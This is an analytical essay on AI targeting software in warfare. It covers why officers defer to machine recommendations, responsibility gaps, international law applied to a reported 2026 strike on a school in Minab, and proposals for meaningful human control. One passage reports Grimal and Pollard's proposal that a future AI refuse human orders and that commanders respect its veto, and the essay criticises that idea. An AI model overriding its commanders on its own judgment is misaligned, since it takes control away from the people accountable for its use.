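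Raz allowed one further exception, for cases where it matters more that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. People should choose their own friends, for example, even if a panel of psychologists might choose better ones. Scharre's view that decisions about force belong to the military profession is similar. But the choice of friends mostly affects the person choosing, while a strike affects the people under it, who gain nothing from an officer's independence if it makes the officer more likely to kill them by mistake. They might still be owed a decision by someone who could understand what their deaths would mean. That is a reason to have a person consider the strike, but hardly a reason to let that person ignore better information.

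### Why reliability is not enough

In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, Darwall (2011) objects that Raz's test supplies "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. His example is a financial adviser whose clients would do better if they always followed the advice. A client who ignores it may be foolish, but the adviser has no standing to demand obedience, and the client need not answer to the adviser for refusing. Raz replied that a person can have a duty to follow a directive without owing that duty to whoever issued the directive.

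Thomas Christiano's example is harder for Raz. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he is so incompetent that the factory will produce less under him than under anyone else. By following their instructions, he acts better on his own reasons for slowing production, so Raz's test seems to give the Nazis authority over him, which most people would deny they have. Nathan Adams proposes that an authority must also be trustworthy and accept responsibility for directing others. Software might be made trustworthy, but nobody has shown how it could accept responsibility.

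Leiter (2010) explains in *On Raz's Claim that an Authoritative Directive Must be Someone's View* that Raz thought an authoritative directive must express somebody's view of what ought to be done. Software may not meet this condition. Leiter discusses a student's suggestion that when judges have a practice of applying moral tests to decide what counts as law, the practice expresses their view, even if a particular rule that passes the tests expresses nobody's. An army that adopts software to rank targets likewise has a view about how to rank them, but it may have no view about a particular target on the list until an officer looks at it.

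In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) go further, arguing that AI outputs justify a belief or an action only when a person vouches for them. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom making a claim means committing yourself to defend it. If a parrot reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red, we can infer that something red is nearby, as we could from a light sensor. But the parrot has not told us anything, because it cannot answer for being wrong. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawk. If the person vouching for an output can only say "the machine said so", that person is asking to be excused, which does not justify the claim.

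This may underrate current AI. A language model can give reasons for a recommendation and change it when an officer mentions a school. Sparrow and Flenady observe that ChatGPT could link "red" to other words but could not stop at a red light. Self-driving software, however, does stop at red lights. For the purpose of getting the decision right, a system that revises its answer in response to new facts is receiving reasons. But it still has nothing to lose if the revised answer is wrong, so an officer who relies on it is relying on whoever tested it and said it was fit for use. If nobody did, the officer is now the one vouching for it, perhaps without knowing.

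### Doing right on a machine's word

Suppose an officer cancels a strike because the software rates it disproportionate, meaning the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. The rating is correct, but the officer could not explain why. Philosophers call this moral deference, and many find it odder than deferring about facts. We readily accept a stranger's word that a bridge is unsafe, but someone who accepts a stranger's word that lying is wrong, without any idea why, seems to be missing something.

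Alison Hills has argued that someone who defers on a moral question lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why an act is right that lets a person explain it and judge similar cases. Paulina Sliwa has defended moral advice, since people who know they are biased or inexperienced may be acting well when they ask someone wiser. Both ideas apply to the officer. Calling off the strike was right, and trusting a well-tested warning over a tired mind may have been a conscientious choice. But the officer exercised moral agency only in deciding to rely on the software, not on whether these particular deaths were justified. The officer still has the capacity to make that judgment and could use it on the next target.

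The officer was using the software within limits if they would have refused to attack a wedding even with the software's approval. If they would have gone ahead, they did the right thing in the first case only because the software happened to be right.

The form of the advice matters too. A warning that there is a clinic 40 meters from the target leaves the officer to judge whether the strike is disproportionate, while a red label reading "disproportionate" makes that judgment for them. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue in *Rage Against the Authority Machines* that moral advice improves people's motivation when it inspires them to act morally instead of merely telling them what to do. It may be unrealistic to expect targeting software to inspire anyone, but it could at least show the officer the clinic. People do not seem to be entirely passive about such advice, either. The cadets who changed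 their minds about sacrificing civilians mostly gave reasons of their own, which fits the title of a 2026 paper by Landes, Francis and Everett, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*.

### When advice becomes an order

Owens, in *What is the problem with authority*, defines commanding people as communicating the intention of "hereby putting them under an obligation". Advice points to reasons a person already has, while a command is meant to create a new one. If a captain says "take the left-hand road," the soldiers now have a duty to take it, even if both roads are equally good.

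By this definition, a target list from a program that ranks buildings is not a command, because the program has neither intentions nor the standing to bind people. But a commander can turn the list into an order by telling the staff to strike everything that scores above 80. Each officer who follows the list then obeys the commander, who has delegated the details to software. The order is the commander's decision, and it may be unlawful. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military, and a score does not remove that duty.

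When an army calls the machine's list advisory but makes officers justify every refusal, it pressures them to follow the list as if it were an order, without the legal protection that an order sometimes gives.

### The duty to refuse and the defense of obedience

Customary international law requires soldiers to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. Grimal and Pollard's *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* describes how national rules on refusal differ. In the United States, a soldier may disobey only if the ordered act is clearly unlawful. In Germany, orders must also respect human dignity and be of use to the service.

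A soldier who obeys an unlawful order usually cannot escape punishment by citing the order. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, allows an exception only if the accused was legally obliged to obey the government or superior who gave the order, the accused did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The article treats all orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful. Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium* calls Article 33 a "contested compromise" and reports that the court first engaged with the defense in *Al Hassan*, in three pages near the end of an 822-page judgment.

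A recommendation from software does not meet these conditions, because a program is neither a government nor a superior, and nobody has a legal duty to obey it. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose that courts treat the AI as a "digital subordinate" of the people who use it.

The reason behind the defense does not apply to software either. *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful order* (Sergio, 2026) quotes an Italian military rule, repealed in 1978, under which a superior's order could excuse a subordinate but the person who gave the order was always liable. The excuse moved the blame up the chain of command to someone who could be held liable. If a user could plead obedience to software, the blame would move to something that no court can punish.

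*Guidance Orders, Coercive Orders* (Vallini, 2026) bases the defense partly on instinctive obedience. If the law makes some allowance for soldiers trained to obey without thinking, officers trained to accept an AI's suggestions in seconds might ask for the same. Article 33 as written does not help them. An army that trains officers to approve suggestions quickly therefore exposes them to a legal risk that it does not impose on a private who obeys a sergeant.

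The user may have a different defense, mistake of fact. An officer who honestly believed that a school was a barracks because the software labeled it one may succeed with this defense if the mistake means that the officer lacked the intent or knowledge the crime requires. The defense depends on what the officer believed, and the label is only evidence of that belief. The defense is also much weaker if the officer had seen a warning that the information was old. If the officer then orders a pilot to strike the target, the pilot might be able to use Article 33 as well, so two people who trusted the same label could have different defenses.

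Grimal and Pollard also want machines to be able to refuse orders. The future AI they propose would check a human's order for breaches of the law of war and for motives such as revenge, and they think commanders should respect its refusal. They compare it to an aircraft's anti-stall system, which corrects a pilot's error. But such systems can be dangerous when they malfunction, as one did before Boeing's 737 Max fleet was grounded. A machine that can only veto an attack is less troubling than one that can order an attack, but soldiers waiting for covering fire can still die if it wrongly refuses.

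### What a responsible follower needs

The duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders would not have helped much in a case from Somalia in 1992, which French recounts in *War and Technology*. Colonel Michael Campbell, a U.S. Marine, had orders to destroy three enemy tanks on the edge of a poor civilian community. As his unit came into range, the turrets turned toward it. His superiors on the radio and the troops around him were shouting for him to attack, but something seemed wrong and he held fire. The hatches opened and Somali children climbed out. They had been playing in the tanks, which the crews had abandoned during the night.

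The order looked entirely lawful, as bad recommendations from software usually will. Campbell needed the freedom to act on a doubt he could not yet explain. French asks how much more pressure Campbell would have felt if an AI system had firmly identified the tanks as urgent targets.

A follower in the British Army's sense can judge, object and refuse, but only with some knowledge of when the guide is likely to be wrong. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, examines the condition that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. An officer who has never seen the software's error rate cannot form such beliefs about it. Even a good error rate may not show which features the software relies on. French describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures, with snow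 behind every wolf and none behind the huskies. It then called any animal in snow a wolf. The graduate students who tested it had all studied machine learning, but too many of them trusted it until the researchers explained the pattern. An officer who knows that a program has learned to associate launchers with tree lines can be suspicious of it near an orchard.

The officer also needs enough time to use that knowledge, and a habit of using it. In a study of flight planning that French cites, 40 percent of pilots reasoned less or not at all when a computer gave them a plan, even though they had tools for exploring alternatives. More time would have helped those pilots only if they had used it to check the plan. A few seconds were enough for Campbell because he was looking at the turrets rather than at a label.

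An officer has a real option to refuse when saying no can lead to another course of action, such as sending a drone for another look, asking for a second opinion or leaving the target until morning. If the only choices on the screen are "approve" and "explain why not," and the next target is already waiting, the officer has little practical ability to refuse.

Campbell was a colonel, and the children proved him right within moments. A lieutenant who rejects a target on a similar hunch has less rank to rely on, and the army is more likely to notice when a refusal spares a launcher than when it spares a family. Protection for refusing therefore has to cover honest refusals that turn out badly. Any inquiry should judge both refusals and approvals by what the officer could see at the time. Otherwise, officers will learn that wrongly agreeing with the software is safer for them than wrongly rejecting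 a target.

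## Who answers for the decision?

Judging officers by what they could see at the time is fair to them, but it may leave nobody to blame. More than 150 people died at the school in Minab, yet if everyone who reviewed it saw only an old label marking it as a military building, each of them has some excuse.

Philosophers since Aristotle have usually set two conditions for blame. The person must have known what they were doing, or been at fault for not knowing, and must have had enough control to do otherwise. A driver whose brakes fail has an excuse if a mechanic approved the brakes last week, but not if the warning light has been on for a month.

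Following an AI can weaken both conditions for responsibility, knowledge and control, because an officer may see only a label and have seconds to question it. But an officer with ten minutes, a live image and a telephone still has plenty of both, and deserves more blame for not using them. Someone else may have the knowledge and control the officer lacks, such as a general who knows the software's error rate and sets the pace of the work.

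### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004. We normally blame a machine's maker or operator because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns may act on rules that nobody wrote or could have predicted. Matthias concluded that societies must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

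Sparrow applied this worry to war in 2007, before he wrote about minotaurs. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers could not control what it had learned, and may have warned that it would sometimes choose wrongly. The commander who launched it did not choose the target. Nobody can punish the aircraft, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that in a just war someone must be able to fairly answer for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

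This argument can apply even when a person must approve every strike. An officer who has a name and 20 seconds to decide, as some Israeli officers reportedly did, is hardly better placed to judge than Sparrow's commander. The army then knows who approved the strike, but there may not be anyone who deserves the blame.

Blame can also be divided among so many people that each bears little of it. Suppose four people each skip a check that had an even chance of revealing a school. If all four had done their checks independently, they would have found the school about 94 percent of the time. Yet each can truthfully say that their own check might well have missed it. Each was somewhat careless, and together they raised the chance of missing the school from about 6 percent to 100 percent.

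### Why the commander might answer

Armies already hold commanders responsible for people without expecting them to direct every movement. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that the gap argument sets too high a standard for control. A commander cannot steer each soldier in a platoon, but can decide whether the platoon attacks. A commander who decides whether to launch an autonomous weapon has similar control over whether it does any harm.

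Lukas Filler reaches a similar conclusion from military practice in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*. The U.S. Navy relieves a ship's captain after a negligent collision even if the captain was asleep at the time, because a captain is supposed to build a crew that acts responsibly without constant supervision. Filler argues that "responsibility follows authority". If nobody answers for a strike, he blames the institution's choices, not the technology.

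A commander can control whether a weapon is used without knowing what it will do. Himmelreich's commander could have kept the weapon on the ground, but may have had no reason to expect its mistake. In the Navy, captains can lose their posts for what happens while they sleep, but that needs much less justification than sending them to prison. Software cannot take part of the blame, as a careless sailor can after a collision, so either the commander takes the software's share as well or nobody does.

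Filler partly answers this by looking for the fault earlier, in the decision to use the system. In his view, a commander who cannot explain when a system is reliable "has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action" to it. Using software without understanding it would then be the commander's own failure, even if the mistake came as a surprise. This is convincing for a commander who chose the software and could see its test results, but harsh on a brigade commander whose headquarters requires it and whose contractor keeps the results secret.

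Filler thinks commanders can also be at fault for refusing AI. In his view, a commander accepts avoidable harm by choosing a slower but more predictable human process over a tightly constrained but less proven AI system that would be more precise.

### Supervisors and integrators

Sven Nyholm, another philosopher, argued in 2018 that we should picture such machines as acting together with people, who start and supervise the partnership, rather than as agents acting by themselves. He compared this to an adult who robs a bank with a child's help. We blame the adult even if the child does most of the work, so the human need not be less to blame when a machine does most of the work.

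The comparison depends on somebody really being in charge. An officer who approves targets too quickly to judge them is more like the child than the adult. Under Nyholm's approach, other supervisors could still be responsible, such as the people who monitor and update a system. But after a bad strike, an investigator would first have to find them, and they might be reluctant to come forward.

An armed force could avoid that search by naming in advance who will answer for a decision. The political scientist Mitja Sienknecht calls one version "proxy responsibility", in which someone answers for the decisions of a system that cannot be held responsible. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) draws attention to integrators, the people who fit an AI system into an existing organization. They work between the developers who build the system and the officials who use it. After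 a failure, people commonly blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrators.

Japanese naval codes in the Second World War show how people can use a code badly even if the mathematics behind it is sound. In 1942, the Japanese reused a codeword for Midway, which helped the Americans discover the coming attack. A year later, they transmitted Admiral Yamamoto's entire itinerary, and the Americans shot down his plane. Müller and colleagues think better integration, including better training for users, would have led to safer habits.

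They are writing about AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war, but targeting software needs integrators too. Somebody decides, for example, whether an alert about outdated information only appears on the screen or blocks a strike until an officer has checked the intelligence. That choice could matter more than anything the officer does later.

Naming someone as responsible for a system does not give them knowledge of it or control over it. A junior engineer who signs for a system but cannot delay its use is a scapegoat the army has chosen in advance. The arrangement is fairer if the named person can test the system and refuse to release it. That person would also have a good reason to use this power, because they would have to explain any failure.

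### When the institution answers

When many people each did something slightly wrong, the armed force or the state may be the best one to hold responsible. It bought the software, set the pace and decided how much checking to require. In the example of the four skipped checks, each person answers for skipping one check that would have worked half the time, while the institution answers for the loss of all four, which together would have worked 94 percent of the time. The institution can also compensate families and change its procedures, which a lieutenant cannot do.

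But a state cannot feel guilt or go to prison, and its taxpayers pay the compensation. For a rich country, the sums may be too small to change anyone's behavior. Officials may also take less care if they know the state will always answer for them. Holding the state responsible therefore does not remove the need to ask what particular people did.

### Crumple zones and car washes

Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone partly from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and much of the blame fell on them. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in a moral crumple zone the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organization behind it.

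Filler worries more about commanders who use the machine to avoid responsibility. He describes AI as a possible "moral car wash", in which a decision passes through data processing, confidence scores and validation steps until the commander feels that the system certified the killing. Senior leaders can then claim they lacked knowledge or control, which shifts the blame down to the operators.

Both can therefore happen after the same strike. If a general avoids blame by saying that the system had passed its tests, and a captain loses their career over the strike, the general has used the car wash and the captain is the crumple zone. One way to check for this is to compare the people who could most easily have prevented the harm with the people the army punished.

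Even blaming "human error" can leave out some of those people. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) points out that verifying a target involves a chain of collection, analysis and classification. AI may have shaped the earlier steps even if a person made the final mistake. To blame the AI would be just as misleading if people had given it old data.

### What the law requires

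International law treats a state's violation and an individual's crime as separate matters, and American military law adds a less serious offense.

| Legal route | Who answers | What an accuser must show |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state | Its armed forces broke the law of armed conflict |
| War crime | An individual | A serious violation, committed with intent or, on some views, recklessly |
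| Command responsibility | A commander | Subordinates committed a crime that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish |
| Dereliction of duty under U.S. military law | A member of the armed forces | The person knew or should have known of a duty and willfully or negligently failed to perform it |

Kumar (2026) explains in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that a state owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation, if it breaks the law of armed conflict. The state must also investigate and, where appropriate, prosecute its own forces.

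In cases that involve AI, the most likely violation is a failure to do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful. What is feasible depends on the time, information and equipment available, so a Patriot crew with a minute to react has to check less than planners who choose a building weeks ahead. Kumar cites commentators who argue that the duty to verify can extend to the highest levels, because a senior commander can order checks that a junior one cannot. Völkerrechtsblog argues that commanders must also verify that the software is reliable. Otherwise, an army could comply by assigning a person to operate an unreliable system.

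Failing to take precautions is not automatically a war crime. Rona (2026) notes in *The Iranian School Strike* that some violations of the law of armed conflict are not crimes. Criminal courts also consider the accused's state of mind. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, meaning knowingly taking an excessive risk, and the International Committee of the Red Cross takes the same view. According to Kumar, the U.S. military generally reads "willfully" more narrowly, to mean deliberately.

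A mistake-of-fact defense can therefore defeat a charge of intentionally attacking a school. It may also defeat a charge of recklessness if the officer had no reason to doubt the label.

That defense can also protect commanders. Command responsibility requires a crime by someone under the commander. If everyone below honestly believed the software's output, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for, and the software itself cannot commit one. Scharf and Bazzy's proposal to treat AI as a "digital subordinate" would solve this only if courts stopped requiring the subordinate to have a guilty mind.

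### Proving what people knew

Secrecy already makes targeting mistakes hard to investigate, and investigators may also struggle to reconstruct why an AI system recommended a target. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), an interview with the legal researcher Marta Bo, warns that the system's opacity could seriously hamper efforts to hold anyone accountable.

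Filler replies that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, because people forget and have reasons to lie. He says an AI system can keep a detailed record of the information it considered and the options it rejected. But he warns that this record is only evidence, and that a person still has to answer for what it shows.

AI may therefore make it easier to prove that an officer was careless but harder to prove a guilty mind. A log showing that an officer approved a strike in 20 seconds without opening the image is strong evidence that the officer did not check. But it doesn't show whether the officer honestly trusted the label, and it may not show how the building got onto the list. The armed force also controls the log and can keep it secret.

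Error rates raise a harder problem. Suppose a commander approves 1,000 recommendations, knowing that about 1 percent are wrong. The commander can be almost certain that some strikes will hit the wrong buildings, but does not know which. A criminal trial usually concerns a particular attack, and the commander could truthfully say that the target of that attack was probably right.

Knowing the error rate should count toward guilt, but it cannot be enough on its own, because all intelligence contains mistakes and every wartime commander knows it. Kumar quotes the Italian jurist Antonio Cassese, who thought a person who shelled a town at a "high and unjustifiable risk" to civilians could be guilty even without wanting to kill any. For a commander with a list of 1,000 targets, whether the risk was justifiable would depend largely on how easily more checking could have reduced it.

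### The legal arguments over Minab

The lawyers who wrote about Minab in March and April 2026 agreed more about the state's responsibility than about that of individuals. In *When Intelligence Fails*, Orenstein (2026), a retired U.S. Army lawyer, found it hard to reconcile the strike with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. He noted that the school was a fixed building and that unclassified satellite images showed its civilian use. But he thought a war crimes prosecution was unlikely to succeed, because nobody who handled the target appeared to have known it was a school.

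Bo drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same apparent failure. She argued that the lapse was so obvious, and the result so foreseeable, that the people responsible could hardly deny intending an unlawful attack or consciously accepting the risk of one. The evidence available in March did not support so strong a claim. Consciously accepting a risk requires some awareness of it, and someone who never looked at a recent image would not have seen the playground. Still, a gross failure to check can be evidence that a person preferred not to know.

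Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, thought the case depended on whether the attack was reckless. It came on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran, and Kumar asked whether the military had prepared a list of protected sites and consulted it. On April 2, more than 100 U.S.-based experts in international law similarly said the strike probably violated the law and could be a war crime if evidence showed that those responsible had been reckless.

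CNN later reported that senior officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, which would be evidence of that kind if the report is accurate. The warnings reportedly concerned the age of the intelligence, so they do not show that anyone knew about the school, but they would make it much harder to argue that nothing had prompted doubt. They would count most heavily against the senior officials who ignored them, and less against an officer who prepared the coordinates and may never have heard about them.

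Orenstein doubted that command responsibility would apply. He wrote that a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it, but that is the Rome Statute's test for civilian superiors. For military commanders, it is enough that they should have known. The bigger obstacle would be showing that a subordinate had committed a crime. The United States is also not a party to the Rome Statute.

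He considered dereliction of duty a more realistic charge, because a prosecutor would not have to prove that anyone meant to hit a school. But the prosecutor would have to connect the failure to a specific person, and the offense covers only uniformed personnel, not a civilian analyst who left a database out of date or a contractor who set up the software badly. The easiest charge to prove could therefore fall on military staff close to the strike even if others had done more to cause it, so the ordinary working of the law might create a moral crumple zone.

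If Maven did process the target, the people who configured it might share responsibility. Orenstein suggests that such software may have "laundered" an old mistake by making it look like confident analysis. According to Bo, planners can choose which data these platforms use and have them flag outdated information, so failing to set this up would itself violate the duty to take precautions. But she thought AI was unlikely to have been the main cause at Minab.

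The UN mission went further in September, concluding that there were "reasonable grounds" to think the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore an American war crime. That standard is much lower than the one a criminal court needs to convict, and courts convict people rather than countries. The conclusion also fits awkwardly with the mission's own finding that the school building was the intended point of impact. An indiscriminate attack is usually one not aimed at a specific military target, but these attackers seem to have aimed precisely at a building they mistook for one.

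Even lawyers who were critical of the war had doubts about the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) calls the attack on Iran an act of aggression and says all sides undoubtedly committed war crimes, but finds the mission's analysis unconvincing. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have made a more convincing case. The mission had little to work with, without American answers to its questions or a full account of the Pentagon's inquiry. Two days before the mission's report came out, Trumbull (2026) argued in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law is poorly suited to giving the public quick answers after attacks that kill civilians.

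The answers were still unsettled in November. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examined the available evidence on whether the strike violated the law of armed conflict. A second part, Just Security's *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (2026), followed a day later.

### Who has answered so far

No punishment or criminal charge over the Minab strike appears to have become public by early December 2026, though a private reprimand would not be visible.

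The Pentagon's inquiry is an administrative investigation under an Army regulation, led by a general outside the chain of command of the people involved. It can establish facts and recommend action, but Kumar writes that it cannot by itself meet the state's duties to prosecute and make reparation. Investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike by the time The Jerusalem Post published *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In June, Amnesty International USA complained in *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) that the public was no closer to learning who was responsible.

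In October, Bloomberg reported that the findings had been nearly finished for months. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that the report would not be released until after the November 3 elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

The American record before Maven was not much better, so AI cannot be the main reason for the lack of accountability. In 2015, U.S. forces repeatedly struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The military found that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, but said "war crimes" usually meant intentional acts, and imposed minimal discipline. Kumar reports that the Pentagon has disciplined people in only a few such cases and often pays victims without admitting wrongdoing.

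In March, Human Rights Watch (2026) called on the United States to publish its findings on Minab and to discipline or prosecute those responsible. Those people might include officials who were not directly involved in targeting. Kumar argues that the inquiry should consider whether Hegseth's cuts to civilian protection contributed to the strike, and cites a ProPublica investigation that found the Pentagon had dismantled 90 percent of its teams for reducing civilian harm. If the cuts did contribute, a general who reports to the Pentagon would have to fault the defense secretary.

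## Proposals for keeping humans in command

Most proposals for keeping humans in command try to change what happens before a strike, since an inquiry afterward comes too late for the people killed. Each proposal deals with only some of the reasons people follow machines. More time to decide, for example, would have helped the Patriot crews, who had about a minute, more than the officials who reportedly ignored warnings before Minab.

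### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons proposed that humans should keep "meaningful" control over lethal force, and many diplomats accepted the principle before anyone had worked out what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to turn it into requirements that engineers could design for. They started from a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, which holds that you control an action if you would have responded to strong reasons against it and if the way you reached the decision was your own. A severe phobia can stop someone from responding to such reasons, and brainwashing can mean that the way they decide is not their own.

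Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both requirements to people and machines working together. Their *tracking* condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the facts those reasons depend on. For example, the system would have to report whether children were in a building, and the plan would have to change if they were.

A target list can be correct and still fail the tracking condition if its entries would not change when the facts do. For example, a list might correctly label a warehouse as a weapons depot using a record from three years ago. The label would be the same if the warehouse had become a clinic last year, so the list does not track what is inside. But the condition applies to the software, the screen and the officer together. An officer with a recent image and the power to remove the entry can supply the tracking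 that the software lacks, while an officer who has only the coordinates cannot.

The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a machine's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. Nobody is in control in this case, even though nobody intends harm, because no single person meets both requirements.

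An officer who approves a list without knowing its error rate does not meet the tracing condition. A general who knows the error rate and set the pace might meet it, in which case responsibility would trace back to the general, as a drunk driver's responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. The officer also has a duty to check before the shift whether the system will allow them to do what they ought to do. Designers must make that check possible, and a contractor who hides the test results prevents it.

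This account is philosophical and offers no experimental evidence that armies that follow it make fewer mistakes. Its practical value is that inspectors can use it to decide what to look for. It also doesn't require a person to approve every shot, so it can be applied to fast defensive weapons. But it leaves open whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them, so two armies could examine the same list and disagree about whether it passes. Meeting its standard for control also doesn't rule out terrible acts. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to break the law is in meaningful control of it, and is guilty for that reason.

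### Dividing decisions within the team

People may end up letting software make moral decisions because nobody specified who should make them. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organization, propose assigning those decisions in advance. They define a moral decision as one that affects human values, such as safety or privacy, and hold that humans must make all of them. A machine may still carry out a decision that a human has made.

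The boundary is blurry. A guided torpedo only carries out the decision to fire it. A naval mine set to explode when it recognizes a certain ship's sound leaves a little more room for error, and an unmanned vessel programmed to attack whatever it classifies as a threat leaves a lot more.

van Diggelen and colleagues describe several ways to arrange a team. In one, a person watches a surveillance drone and takes over when civilians appear. In another, the person decides before takeoff that the drone may not fly low over civilians, and the drone keeps to that rule. Deciding early allows more time to think but less knowledge of the situation, so they recommend making moral decisions beforehand where possible and adjusting them at the last minute. A machine might also recognize a morally sensitive situation and pass it to a human.

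A targeting staff could use the same arrangement. It might require a colonel to judge any target within 200 meters of a school, and have software pick out those cases. This would save the colonel's attention for the targets that most need it. But software with an outdated map would miss targets near a school that isn't on the map, and a colonel who receives a case with 20 seconds left would be blamed for the decision without having had enough time to judge it.

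The proposal is less clear about advice from machines. Taken literally, its definition of control rules out any autonomous machine behavior that influences the outcome of a moral decision. That would forbid ranked target lists, since the order affects who is attacked first. Yet the same chapter accepts software that compares plans and estimates civilian harm. Accepting such software is more practical, but it means the machine can still influence a decision that a human has the authority to make.

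So far the approach has had only a small trial. Eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual mission with unarmed robot dogs, set after an explosion in an apartment building. Several said that human control mattered but should not add to their workload, for example by making them approve many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. The trial did not compare ways of dividing decisions, so it cannot show whether any of them reduces deference.

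### Limits on targets, area and time

When a weapon must act faster than a person can, a commander can still decide beforehand where it may act. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states limit autonomous weapons by type of target, area, duration and scale of use. Crews already use the Goalkeeper, a ship's gun that can fire by itself, in roughly this way. According to van Diggelen and colleagues, they use its autonomous mode only against fast incoming missiles in open water, where targets are easy to identify and debris does less harm.

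A similar proposal would keep armed ground robots on open battlefields and out of cities. Soldiers would then have to take the risks in the city instead. These limits can also fail if the situation changes, as when refugees cross a field that had been empty. A short time limit helps because someone has to check the situation again before renewing it.

Armies could set such limits for target lists too. They could let software propose rocket launchers but never houses, or have it drop any building from the list once its record is a year old. The second rule would have required someone to look at the school in Minab again, but only if no one could waive it as easily as officials reportedly ignored the alerts.

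### Slowing down

Slower review deals with deference caused by haste. It need not slow the whole force by much, because several people can review different targets at the same time. If each target takes ten minutes to check, one officer can check 48 in an eight-hour shift, and 21 officers can check 1,000. The main drawback is that the army needs more staff, which undoes part of the saving that made the software attractive.

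More staff will not help the operator of a C-RAM gun, because a mortar shell lands in seconds. For such weapons, militaries can either set limits in advance or speed up the operator, perhaps with a brain-computer interface, which carries the risks that Enemark describes.

The Pentagon, by contrast, is pushing for speed. A strategy memo summarized in Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) treats "speed wins" as a guiding expectation and requires monthly reports on how quickly leading AI projects deploy and complete their operational cycles. Teams tend to improve whatever they have to report. If they report their speed but not how many bad recommendations their reviewers caught, careful review will look like a delay.

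### What the officer sees, and when

Displaying uncertainty is meant to help people who trust the software too much because they don't know how often it is wrong. The screen might show that a label is 70 percent likely to be right, or that the latest image is four years old. The West Point cadets took account of how well an adviser had been tested, but the young civilians hardly did, so people may need training to use such information.

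The software's confidence scores have to match how often it is right. If it labels 100 buildings with 90 percent confidence, about 90 of those labels should be correct, and an army can check this only by testing a sample. Confidence also depends on the data the software was given. A program could report 99 percent confidence that an old record lists a barracks, but the building could still be a school.

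Another design makes officers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This should at least prevent the AI's answer from shaping their first look at the evidence. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think when they get AI advice, in this case about food. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance more than simply explaining the AI's answers did, but people liked the most effective designs least.

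The military experiments are a reason for caution about having people judge before they see a machine's answer. Holbrook's volunteers did so and still reversed most of their identifications when a robot disagreed, though by then they had no evidence left to look at. Judging first did create a record of every reversal, so an army could send those cases to a second officer who has not seen either answer.

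Judging first is also harder when the software has chosen what to look at. An officer can judge an unlabeled image of a truck, but already knows that something made the system select it. Mixing in images that the software did not flag would hide that clue and might reveal targets or civilians the software had missed, but it would take more of the officer's time.

### Training, practice and records

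Letting people see a machine fail may do more than telling them not to trust it too much. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports a laboratory experiment in which 24 people managed a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Those who experienced the aid's rare failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although this did not remove the risk of following bad advice. A targeting course could include planted errors for the same purpose. But officers might learn to spot the course's errors and miss unfamiliar ones, or start rejecting good advice.

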